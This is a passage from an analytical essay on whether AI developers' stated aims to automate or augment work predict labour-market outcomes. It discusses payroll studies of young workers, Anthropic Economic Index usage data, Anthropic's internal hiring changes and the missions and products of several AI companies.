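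Differences between the three designs could explain part of the disagreement. A fall in the price of robots lowers a manufacturer's costs, so a study that starts from prices should pick up the extra sales. In a comparison between regions, if a factory with robots takes customers from one without them in another region, both regions change, and the gap between them doesn't measure the effect on the country.

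Still, someone who knew only that robot makers intended to automate factory work would have made the same forecast for all three countries. Most of the difference in outcomes probably comes from how employers, unions and customers responded. In Germany, much of the harm fell on young people who would otherwise have started factory careers, and an average for existing workers would not include them.

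### Young workers and AI

Young people also appear to bear most of the early effects of AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records from the American company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect and followed employment from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026.

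Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group is now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no sign of widespread job losses, since employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of jobs.

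The gap arises because firms have hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because those already in the jobs have become more likely to leave or lose them. Base pay has hardly changed. Within the occupations it affects, AI has so far not harmed existing workers, whereas mechanical telephone switching harmed existing operators most. The payroll records don't show what happened to the people firms didn't hire.

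Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether it matters how people use AI. They compared occupations using conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which the company had sorted by whether Claude did the task or helped a person do it. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely occupations differ), employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. Augmenting use had no clear relation to young workers' employment, but where it was one standard deviation higher, employment of people aged 41 to 49 grew by about 2.4 points more. More recent usage data gave similar results.

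This is the best evidence so far that the difference between automating and augmenting matters for AI, but it is about use rather than developers' aims. All the conversations were with one developer's models, so differences between developers cannot explain why some occupations had more automating use than others. The explanation has to be the tasks themselves or what users chose to do with the same product.

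### The dispute over the canaries

Critics have proposed several other explanations for the fall in young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of them by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. The table shows how far employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Differences between occupations that the estimate adjusts for | Gap in employment growth |
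|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Rising interest rates are an obvious possible explanation, suggested by Iscenko and Curto Millet, because the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for rates makes almost no difference, but the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020. It mainly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on office work.

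Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the estimate that adjusts for everything is too imprecise to rule out zero. Graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, such as learning lost during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI is best at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. Both explanations are plausible, and the data can hardly separate them because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. The comparison of automating and augmenting use doesn't adjust for education.

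The timing also raises doubts about the AI explanation, because Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The end of the pandemic boom can account for the first 13 points lost, but not for the gap's continued growth for more than three years after the boom had unwound.

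Brynjolfsson and colleagues also discuss a rival study by Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements. In their data, much of the apparent effect of AI disappears after adjusting for remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted that firms would hire a smaller share of young people. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, and it isn't clear which data are better. Online profiles cover only people who choose to post them, while the ADP clients in the sample are mostly larger firms.

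National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps, of 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which explains some of the difference. Young people may also have moved to small new firms that the payroll sample leaves out.

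The strongest independent support comes from the economist Tucker, who used government hiring records. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the study found a similar pattern by age and industry and little role for interest rates, but also trends that began before ChatGPT. The fall in entry-level hiring for office work is therefore probably real, but how much of it AI caused is still unclear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their own findings as early indicators, not causal estimates.

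### What AI inventors are patenting

Patents give an earlier view of where invention is heading than employment data, which can only show the effects of AI that firms already use. In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) draw on an analysis of 24,758 AI-related patents from the previous decade and conclude that automation dominates. Most of the patents concern predictable tasks that people do alone. The more novel ones concern mental and less predictable work, also done alone. Few patents of either kind deal with collaboration.

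In health care, for instance, they found many patents for automatic analysis of heart and MRI scans and fewer for systems that help doctors plan treatment. They attribute the pattern partly to rewards for quick savings on labour, the competitive pressure that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. They also blame their own field, the study of how people and computers work together, for having little influence on industry. AI patents cite 13.4 percent of the papers from its leading conferences, compared with 25 percent in fields such as computer vision.

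The conclusion is probably right about the general direction but depends heavily on the type of task. An assistant can either help or replace a person working alone on a predictable task. Software that reads scans might give a radiologist a second opinion or do the radiologist's job, and the patent won't show which. Patents also leave out inventions that companies prefer to keep secret. A general-purpose AI model is particularly hard to classify, because the same model can automate one customer's work and augment another's.

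An AI tool meant to augment work may fail to do so in use, even if the developer builds exactly what it intended. Constantinides and Quercia describe an experiment in which an AI system was at least as accurate as nearly two thirds of the participating radiologists. Giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. They often overruled its confident predictions and relied on its uncertain ones.

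### What a direct test would need

To test whether aims predict any of this, researchers would need a record of them from before anyone knew the results. They could collect founding documents, funding applications and internal projections like AT&T's, and ask people who don't know the outcomes to grade each one on a scale from automating to augmenting. They would also need data on each developer's capability, funding and main customers, to check whether aims improve predictions based on these factors alone.

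Researchers would then have to trace each product to the employers who bought it, and compare hiring and pay there with similar employers who didn't. Occupation-wide statistics are too coarse for this. Autor and colleagues link most occupations to dozens of patents per decade and some to thousands, so one developer's influence couldn't be separated from the others'. ADP's records wouldn't be enough either, because the employers in them are anonymous.

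A study like this is feasible for the early links. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each link has a correlation of 0.6. Developers' aims would then have a correlation of 0.36 with how employers use their products and about 0.22 with workers' position. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting these correlations at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 60 developers for the one with use and about 165 for the one with workers' position. They would surely measure aims or outcomes badly, so they would need more developers than this.

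A forecast based on developers' aims would also have to be judged against one based on breakthrough patents. Autor and colleagues found that fields of technology with 10 percent more breakthrough patents produced about 4 percent more patents two decades later, after controlling for how many other patents they already had. Someone in 2026 could therefore use current breakthroughs to forecast part of what inventors will patent in the 2040s, without knowing the inventors' aims.

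## How businesses and users put AI models to work

Records of how people use AI models show the link between a product and its use more directly than patents do. Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on samples of conversations with its Claude models. The Index covers only one developer, but it can show how much use varies while the developer stays the same. If use varies a lot, a developer's intent is a weak guide to what customers do with its model.

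### How the Index sorts conversations

A Claude model assigns each sampled conversation to one of five types, which Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. The invented examples below concern a mechanic who has just repaired an aircraft.

| Type | What happens | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a whole task | The mechanic has Claude turn notes into a repair report | Automation |
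| Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the user responds to the result | The mechanic asks for a report, then for a shorter one | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude work on the task together | They draft the report section by section | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | The mechanic asks what a fault code means | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on finished work | The mechanic asks Claude to check a report | Augmentation |

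Feedback loops, which count as automation, are hard to distinguish from task iteration, which counts as augmentation. If a mechanic asks for a report and then requests three changes, the conversation could reasonably be classified as either.

The Index's two categories also differ from automation and augmentation in the task model, because they describe only who does the work inside the conversation. If a mechanic asks Claude about a fault code instead of paying a specialist, the Index would count this as augmentation, although the specialist has lost work to a machine. Such cases seem to be common. In a 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic found that 27 percent were saving money on services they would otherwise have had to buy.

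Delegating a task also doesn't mean losing a job, since an aircraft mechanic who delegates paperwork still has aircraft to repair. Many conversations aren't about a job. Anthropic classifies about 35 percent of conversations as personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

### From augmentation to automation and back

On Claude's chat product, automation overtook augmentation during 2025 and then fell behind again.

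| Conversations sampled | Augmentation | Automation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

In the January 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the August figures had overstated the speed of the change. It still saw an underlying trend towards automation, because automation's share was higher in November than at the start of the year.

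Three readings are too few to establish a trend, especially when the measurement method changed between them. Appel and colleagues sorted the August conversations with a newer Claude model than Anthropic had used in March. When they sorted them again with the older model, the automated share was 45 percent instead of 49. That 4-point difference is as large as the fall from August to November and half as large as the rise since January. Directive use rose substantially with either model, and across many occupations, so people probably did delegate more in August.

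Why users delegated more work to AI matters for workers. Appel and colleagues suggest that models may have improved enough to complete more tasks, which would put the people who do those tasks at greater risk. Or users may have learned how to delegate, in which case those who adapt best could earn more. There is some evidence of learning. Built In's *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job* reports Anthropic's finding that long-standing users were 5 percent more likely to get a successful result, and that differences in models, tasks and countries explained little of this. But people who get good results are also more likely to remain users.

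Changes to the product may have contributed to the reversal in November. That autumn Anthropic had added file creation, a memory that lasts between conversations, and reusable instructions for particular kinds of work. Anthropic suggests that these features encouraged people to stay involved. Most of the increase in augmentation came from task iteration, which fits this explanation, but Anthropic didn't test it.

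Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that the November data showed AI mostly helping people do their jobs instead of putting them out of work. The data don't support the second part of that claim, because a conversation cannot show whether the user's colleague still has a job. "Mostly" also overstates augmentation's lead over automation, which was 7 points in November. Three months earlier, augmentation had trailed by 2 points.

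Later changes in method make the series harder to extend. Earlier editions each covered about a week, such as 5 to 12 February 2026. Since the June 2026 edition, Anthropic has sampled conversations continuously, so it can detect swings that a one-week sample would miss or exaggerate. Requests about tax, for example, were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. The June edition also combines chat with Cowork, where Claude can work on a task for hours, and its main text gives no overall split between automation and augmentation.

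### When a company's software sends the requests

Businesses can also connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), so that a program sends the requests instead of a person. Appel and colleagues found that 77 percent of API use was automation in August 2025, compared with about half of use on the chat product. The 77 percent is a share of uses, so one firm that sends a million requests counts as much as a thousand firms that send a thousand each. Fortune (2025) instead reported the figures as shares of businesses, with 77 percent using Claude for automation and 12 percent using it collaboratively.

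The 28-point gap between the two products is much larger than any change over time within chat. Anthropic's general aims can hardly explain the gap, since it was selling both products in the same month. The products differ in their customers, their tasks and their form, since a program that sends a request usually has no way to discuss the answer.

The labels can mislead here too, because the transcripts can be identical whether or not the AI has replaced someone. Suppose an airline's software sends Claude 10,000 repair reports overnight to summarize, and mechanics read the summaries in the morning. Every request counts as directive, yet the mechanics have the same jobs as before and better information. If the airline then dismisses the clerk who used to write the summaries, the same requests have replaced a person.

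Price seems to have only a weak effect on what businesses choose to automate. Appel and colleagues found that the most common tasks in the API data tended to cost more than rarer ones, and concluded that the model's abilities and the value of automating the task mattered more than price. Many complex uses also require a firm to reorganise its data first, which can be expensive. By November 2025, office and administrative tasks had grown to 13 percent of API use. Anthropic took this as a sign that firms were automating routine work such as processing documents and managing email.

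The overall balance between automation and augmentation can change when customers move from one product to another, even if nobody uses either product differently. Suppose automation makes up 45 percent of chat use and 77 percent of API use. If chat accounts for 70 percent of all use and the API for the rest, about 55 percent of all use is automated. If chat's share falls to 30 percent, the automated share rises to about 67 percent, but anyone who followed only the chat figures would see no change.

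Many businesses already use AI for more than single tasks. In the survey for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57 percent of organisations used agents for work with several stages, and 16 percent used them for processes that span several teams or functions. Anthropic sells such agents, so its survey is weak evidence of how common they are among businesses in general.

### Claude Code compared with chat

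In June 2026, Anthropic made a closer comparison between Claude Code, its agent for programming that people also use for other work, and chat and Cowork combined. It scored how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy). Translations score low because the original text largely determines the result, while building a website scores high because it involves many choices.

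The average score was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and it was higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared. About two thirds of the gap, or roughly 0.25 points, came from people delegating more of the same tasks. The rest came from differences in what people used each product to make. For example, people made similar requests for blog posts and articles in both places, but the median conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while Claude Code users typically wrote a single prompt.

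Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. Opus, its more capable model, handled 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of the other conversations, which could have explained the gap. But Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher when Anthropic compared only conversations with Sonnet, a less capable model.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison does not show that Claude Code causes people to delegate, because users choose which product to open. Someone who wants to argue over every paragraph will probably open a chat window, while someone who already has an outline and a folder of sources may prefer Claude Code.

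Such choices could produce a gap of this size without any help from the product. Suppose there are two kinds of user. Delegators give Claude an average autonomy of 3.6 whichever product they use, and collaborators give it 3.0. If delegators make up 20 percent of chat users and 80 percent of Claude Code users, the averages are

chat: 0.2 × 3.6 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 3.12

Claude Code: 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 3.48.

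In this example the gap is 0.36, almost exactly what Anthropic found, even though the product has no effect on anyone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to one product or the other and ask them all to write the same blog post.

Both explanations are probably partly right. People can delegate less to a product that can't open files or run programs, so a developer that builds an agent makes more delegation possible. A December 2025 study of Anthropic's staff found that Claude Code generally took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

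People vary a good deal in how much they delegate within those limits. In the 2026 survey, women's automation share was 7.3 points lower than men's in similar occupations, perhaps partly because women used Claude Code less. Appel and colleagues adjusted for differences in tasks and still found that people in countries with little Claude use delegated more than people elsewhere.

If Claude Code grows faster than chat, delegation will probably increase, whether the product encourages people to delegate or merely attracts those who already wanted to. A forecaster may therefore not need to know which explanation is right. But a developer that wants its users to stay more involved needs to know, because redesigning the product will work only if the design affects what people do. Both can learn more from the mix of products a company sells than from a general statement of its aims, which would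 apply equally to chat and Claude Code.

Users can delegate more to an AI model without doing less themselves. In conversations related to the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmentation than displacement. If so, the people who gain most from augmentation already earn the most, as with personal computers.

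### The people who delegate most expect to gain

Anthropic linked its survey to samples of the respondents' sessions and found that people who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about its effect on their work. They were more likely than others to expect AI to improve their pay and their chances of finding a new job, and to think that it had made their skills more valuable.

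This seems to conflict with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that young workers' employment grew less in occupations where AI was used more for automation. But the person who delegates a task is often not the person who would otherwise have done it. A senior engineer may gain from giving Claude the work that a junior engineer used to do. The respondents seem to see it this way. Only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60 percent chance of losing theirs.

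The respondents are not typical workers. About 30 percent work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of employed Americans, and Anthropic excluded people who rarely used Claude. Enthusiasts may delegate more and expect more. Anthropic found much the same pattern after adjusting for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is a rough measure of enthusiasm. People who lost their jobs to AI may also have had less reason to keep using Claude for work, which would make them less likely to appear in the survey.

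### More output, fewer hires

Usage logs don't show what employers do with the time AI saves. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and start-ups.

Employers received most of the benefits. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (发现明日产品的, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that among uses with a clear benefit, about 55 percent raised the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs and 7 percent directly benefited employees. Only 1 percent gave employees more rest. One executive found that staff were reluctant to disclose the 10 hours a week AI saved them, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs. Some supervisors used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to ask employees why their efficiency had dropped.

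Who gets those 10 hours depends on what an employer can observe and what employees can keep to themselves or negotiate. Anthropic could have built the same tool whether it wanted the hours to go to the employer or to the employees.

About two thirds of the companies in Neely (2026), *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating a job that someone held. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an AI agent began checking documents against its approval rules. A few companies hired more because of AI.

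The split between output and cost therefore doesn't measure whether AI augments or automates work. Suppose an airline has 100 mechanics and its fleet grows by a fifth. If a new tool makes each mechanic 20 percent more productive, the same 100 people can maintain the larger fleet. The airline would report higher output and no layoffs, but without the tool it would have hired 20 more mechanics.

Some of the losses fall outside the companies' own payrolls, so a study of American employees alone would miss them. Nine companies cut back on outside contractors for work such as software development, customer service and legal services. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that contractors abroad were hit particularly hard, which the researchers consider a possible early warning for countries that export such services.

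Automation and augmentation were often part of the same change. Coding agents let staff in sales, operations and finance build tools that had required a developer. Of the about 100 pieces of AI-built company software that the researchers could classify, 80 percent automated tasks that people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets. But according to Faisal, the most valuable uses involved reorganising jobs around the technology. Some companies put one person in charge of a whole process, and others moved staff to work that the models couldn't do, such as strategic decisions.

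Employers also responded differently when AI could do beginners' work. One company decided that it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could query its databases themselves with AI. Neely points out that writing and defending such queries teaches juniors what to question in the results. When Claude began drafting documents that junior lawyers used to write, law firms had the juniors review the drafts with senior lawyers so that the juniors could still develop judgement.

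Anthropic chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy, and all were its customers, so firms that had tried Claude and given up are missing. Managers may be more willing to describe a hiring freeze than a layoff. The findings are still plausible, because they fit the payroll evidence on young workers. They are also compatible with the view of Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, that AI had not yet significantly affected the US labour market as a whole.

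### Anthropic as its own customer

Anthropic is both the developer and a large user of its models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) describes how the company's agents had changed the work of its staff.

By August, agents that employees directed were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for employees and excluded any wait longer than 30 minutes from the agents' time. The ratio doesn't show that agents did six times as much work, since an employee who runs six agents at once can reach it even if each does less in an hour than a person would. Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) notes that the researchers never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

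The evidence that output rose is better, because Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees as they adopted new tools. Engineers submitted about five times as many code changes as they had six months earlier. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, describes a comparison of 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. The adopters wrote much more code, and colleagues were no more likely to delete or reverse code written by agents than code written by people. Wilmers and colleagues caution that more code is not necessarily better code, and that employees did not adopt the tools at random.

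The junior share of new technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. However, the company tripled in size within a year, while technical staff went from 61 to 56 percent of the total. The periods don't match exactly, but roughly, a company that grew from 100 to 300 employees would have gone from 61 technical staff, about 13 of them junior, to 168, about 24 of them junior. The number of junior technical staff therefore probably rose, even as beginners' chances of getting one of the new jobs fell.

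It isn't certain how much of the change in hiring was due to AI. Only about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said in April that they were hiring less because of it. A company that grows this fast and can attract experienced people might hire fewer beginners anyway. But most managers said that AI had changed which skills they looked for, and they increasingly valued autonomy and judgement, which beginners have had less chance to demonstrate.

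Existing employees did better. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a team that wrote short texts for Anthropic's website until the spring, when it started using AI to write them. Its members then moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. In the task model's terms, AI automated their old tasks and created new ones, and the same people got the new work. Anthropic also gives employees shares in the company and tries to identify jobs at risk. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measures directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring, because protecting employees doesn't help people the company never hires.

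*Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. The newspaper noted that Anthropic might list on the stock market as early as November. A company about to sell shares has a reason to show that its product can do the work of many employees, and nobody outside Anthropic can check its internal data. The comparison of agents' hours with people's should therefore be discounted. The fall in junior hiring is less flattering to the company, but publishing it also promotes what the agents can do.

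The study also describes hypothetical start-ups in which a single founder directs swarms of agents and earns billions. AI would augment such a founder enormously, but the firm would have no employees to share the proceeds with. Wilmers and colleagues recommend that technology companies give workers shares, but this would not distribute the earnings of a firm that has no workers.

### Too much for people to check

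Agents have also made human attention scarce at Anthropic. Agents spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The share of sessions that employees spent managing agents, rather than doing the work itself, rose from 10 to 22 percent. (Bot Mutiny gives this as 22 percent of employees' time, which is a different measure.) The median employee also spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

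Hochstein connects this to cognitive systems engineering, a field that studies how people work with automated systems. One of its main ideas is that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. Gwern's argument about tools and agents is less reassuring, because it suggests that if agents spend most of their time waiting for people, a company can gain a great deal by requiring human approval less often.

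People may also approve an agent's choices without really making the decision themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. At points where more than one choice was reasonable, the researchers randomly picked which option the agent would favour. The analysts went along with it 86 percent of the time. If there were two options at each point and the agent had no influence, they would have agreed with it about half the time. The analysts still had their jobs and the final say, so most people would call this augmentation, but the agent strongly influenced their decisions.

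## What AI companies say they want and what they build

The companies that build these agents also publish what they want AI to do for people. Comparing those statements with their products tests whether a developer's aim predicts what it builds. Mechanize wants to automate all work, while Thinking Machines Lab and the start-up humans& want AI to work with people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft make promises so broad that almost any product would fit them.

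### The largest developers

OpenAI has described its goal in several ways. Its charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* reported in April 2018. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) instead described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans" and could be a "great force multiplier for human ingenuity and creativity". *Our principles*, by chief executive Altman (April 2026), made empowerment one of five principles and gave the goal as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible".

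The 2018 definition suggests automation and the later phrases suggest augmentation, but they don't contradict each other. An AI system that can do an aircraft mechanic's whole job can also help her do it, and OpenAI mostly lets customers choose whether to replace workers or assist them. It sells ChatGPT to individuals and businesses, along with Codex, an agent that writes and tests software. A forecaster relying only on the 2018 definition would have correctly expected OpenAI's products to become more autonomous. But Anthropic's and Microsoft's products did too, so the definition adds little to what the forecaster could have inferred from the technology.

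Altman's principles are more about access to AI than about work. He presents a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power in a decentralised way. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he leaves out another possibility, a market with many competing providers. Everyone could have access to AGI and still have to rent it from OpenAI. Altman also attributes OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power to a belief in universal prosperity, but a company that cared only about profit might buy just as much.

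One commitment in OpenAI's charter would be much easier to check. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing and help it, typically once the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This specifies what OpenAI would do, when it would do it and what it would give up. The charter has no comparable commitment about workers.

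Anthropic's corporate purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, which doesn't specify whether AI should do people's work or help them with it. Its products don't make this clear either, because businesses that connect their own software to Claude automate far more of their tasks than people who chat with it do.

Microsoft's Copilot brand expresses an aim to augment work, since a copilot assists a pilot who remains in charge. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggested code while a programmer typed. Microsoft later extended the name to its office software, and from late 2024 it also let businesses use Copilot products to build agents that start and finish work on their own. The brand name doesn't reflect that change. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, from November 2025, presents AI as a way of "making us collectively the best version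 of ourselves", which could describe either assistants or autonomous agents.

### Start-ups that want to keep people involved

Investors have put a lot of money behind augmentation. Bowden's *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation* (2026) reports that humans& aims to strengthen people's contribution at work rather than replace it. SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026) reports that the company was three months old in January 2026 and had about 20 AI experts, so it raised roughly $24 million for each of them. The round shows that a company that aims to augment work can raise money, but investors were betting on a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other large companies, and might have invested as much if the same people had promised automation.

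Thinking Machines Lab has released more products to judge. Mira Murati founded it after leaving her job as OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2024. In an early statement, the company promised systems that "work with people collaboratively" instead of focusing only on full autonomy. Its aim was much the same in July 2026, when its mission, set out in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, was to "build AI that extends human will and judgment".

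Thinking Machines Lab's first product, Tinker, lets customers use their own data to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Tinker was still the company's only product when Axios published *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* in March 2026. The company then previewed what it calls interaction models, which can interrupt a conversation and add context as a person might. Both products fit the company's aim well.

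Inkling, which the company released on 15 July, fits its mission less neatly. It is a general-purpose model with open weights, so anyone can download and adapt it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) recommends it as a base for customisation and concedes that stronger models exist. But the company also trained it to write software and use tools as an agent. In one demonstration, people asked Inkling to turn itself into a model that never uses the letter "e". Inkling planned the work, generated training data and a test, ran the training and loaded the new weights. This gives the customer a customised model, as the mission promises, but it also automates work that a machine-learning engineer would otherwise have done.

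This doesn't make the company insincere, because it accepts in its mission essay that machines should do whatever they can do reliably on their own. A developer that follows this principle will automate more tasks as models become more reliable, without changing its aim, which complicates forecasts based on that aim. Murati also still wants to build superintelligence, though with people closely involved, according to AI Directory's account of an interview with WIRED.

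The mission essay also argues that a lab selling everyone the same model profits by absorbing what makes each customer distinct, whereas Thinking Machines profits when its customers have knowledge that others lack. It adds that much of this knowledge is tacit and changes constantly, as when a chef works on a recipe, so the AI has to keep learning from the people who do the work. The essay cites Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back onto an automated production line to develop its skills.

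The argument is stronger for organisations than for the people who work in them. Suppose an airline uses Tinker to train a model on 20 years of its mechanics' notes. The airline then owns a model that its rivals cannot rent. But a newly hired mechanic can use it to draw on what only the experienced ones used to know. Whether the experienced mechanics stay valuable depends on how quickly their knowledge goes out of date. The airline needs them to keep teaching the model if aircraft change every year, but may not if the same faults recur for decades.

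### What happened to Workshop Labs

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that governments and companies that no longer need people will lose their reason to care for them. After writing it, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine founded Workshop Labs to build AI for individual workers, which the company advertised as "AI that makes you irreplaceable". Users would add their emails, documents and calendars, and a model would learn their voice and knowledge from these and stay up to date.

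Such a model could easily have the opposite effect. If it really thinks "just like you", as the company promised, whoever controls it may no longer need you. Workshop Labs therefore depended on privacy and personal control at least as much as on model quality. A mechanic's personal model improves her bargaining position if she can take it to her next job, but it could weaken her position if it sits on her employer's servers.

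In 2026 Thinking Machines absorbed Workshop Labs. The two companies had similar ideas, and the Thinking Machines mission essay cites *The Intelligence Curse* on the danger of power that does not depend on people. Those ideas may have a better chance at a company with $2 billion in venture funding and its own models than at a small start-up. But anyone who predicted from the founders' aim that Workshop Labs would be an independent company selling to workers would have been wrong within about a year.

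Drago's countermarket, in which people pay for tools that keep them employable, now has one fewer independent seller. Thinking Machines aims its tools mainly at developers and organisations. If it begins selling personal models that workers own, the original aim will have survived the change of company. If the Workshop Labs team mostly helps employers customise models, the mission statement will still express that aim, but the customers will be employers instead of workers. Who the customers are probably matters more than the stated mission in determining who gains.

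### How a shared supplier makes models alike

Mechanize has kept closest to its stated aim. It announced in April 2025 that it wanted to automate the whole economy, and it sells training environments meant to make that possible. It is starting with software engineering tasks, in which a model might have to build a feature, reorganise code or find a bug. Mechanize doesn't train models and plans no consumer products for the foreseeable future, so its effect on workers depends entirely on what its customers do.

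Those customers are AI labs, which use the environments for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes whatever behaviour earns high grades more likely. If an environment has no colleague to consult and the grade depends on whether the finished code works, a model learns to finish the work alone and cannot learn when to ask for help.

In an invented example, two labs each have 100 training tasks. The model is rewarded for working alone in 20 of them at the lab that prefers augmentation and in 80 at the lab that prefers automation. If both labs then buy the same new tasks from one supplier, and all of those tasks reward working alone, the gap between the labs' percentages shrinks.

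| Tasks bought by each lab | Augmenting lab, share of solo tasks | Automating lab, share of solo tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| 100 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| 300 | 80% | 95% | 15 points |

The labs' aims still correctly predict which lab has more solo tasks, but the difference between them shrinks. Both move towards automation, even though neither has changed its aim.

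The augmenting lab could refuse to buy, but it could lose sales if customers compare models by how much work they can finish unaided. Thinking Machines complains that the most common measure of AI progress is the length of software task a model can complete by itself. The company argues that measuring what people and AI achieve together is harder, and that no lab can do it alone because each organisation has to judge whether its own staff have become better at their work. A supplier can run a coding test thousands of times overnight, but a test with people can go only as fast as they work. Developers might therefore train models for autonomy simply because it is easy to grade.

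It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice. Mechanize doesn't name its customers, and a lab could add simulated colleagues to the environments it buys or use those environments for only a small part of training. A supplier could also specialise in environments that reward good collaboration, and sharing that supplier would pull labs towards augmentation. Labs also have more in common than their environment suppliers. Staff move between companies, and Nvidia has invested in humans& and supplies Thinking Machines with chips.

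### What workers want and what start-ups build

If employers and investors decide what developers build, workers' preferences may have little influence. Shao, Zope and colleagues tested this in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) by comparing what workers want with what start-ups offer. The Stanford researchers, who included Brynjolfsson, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers considered how much they enjoyed each task in their job and whether they feared losing that job, then rated how much they would like an AI system to do the task completely. They rated 844 tasks in all.

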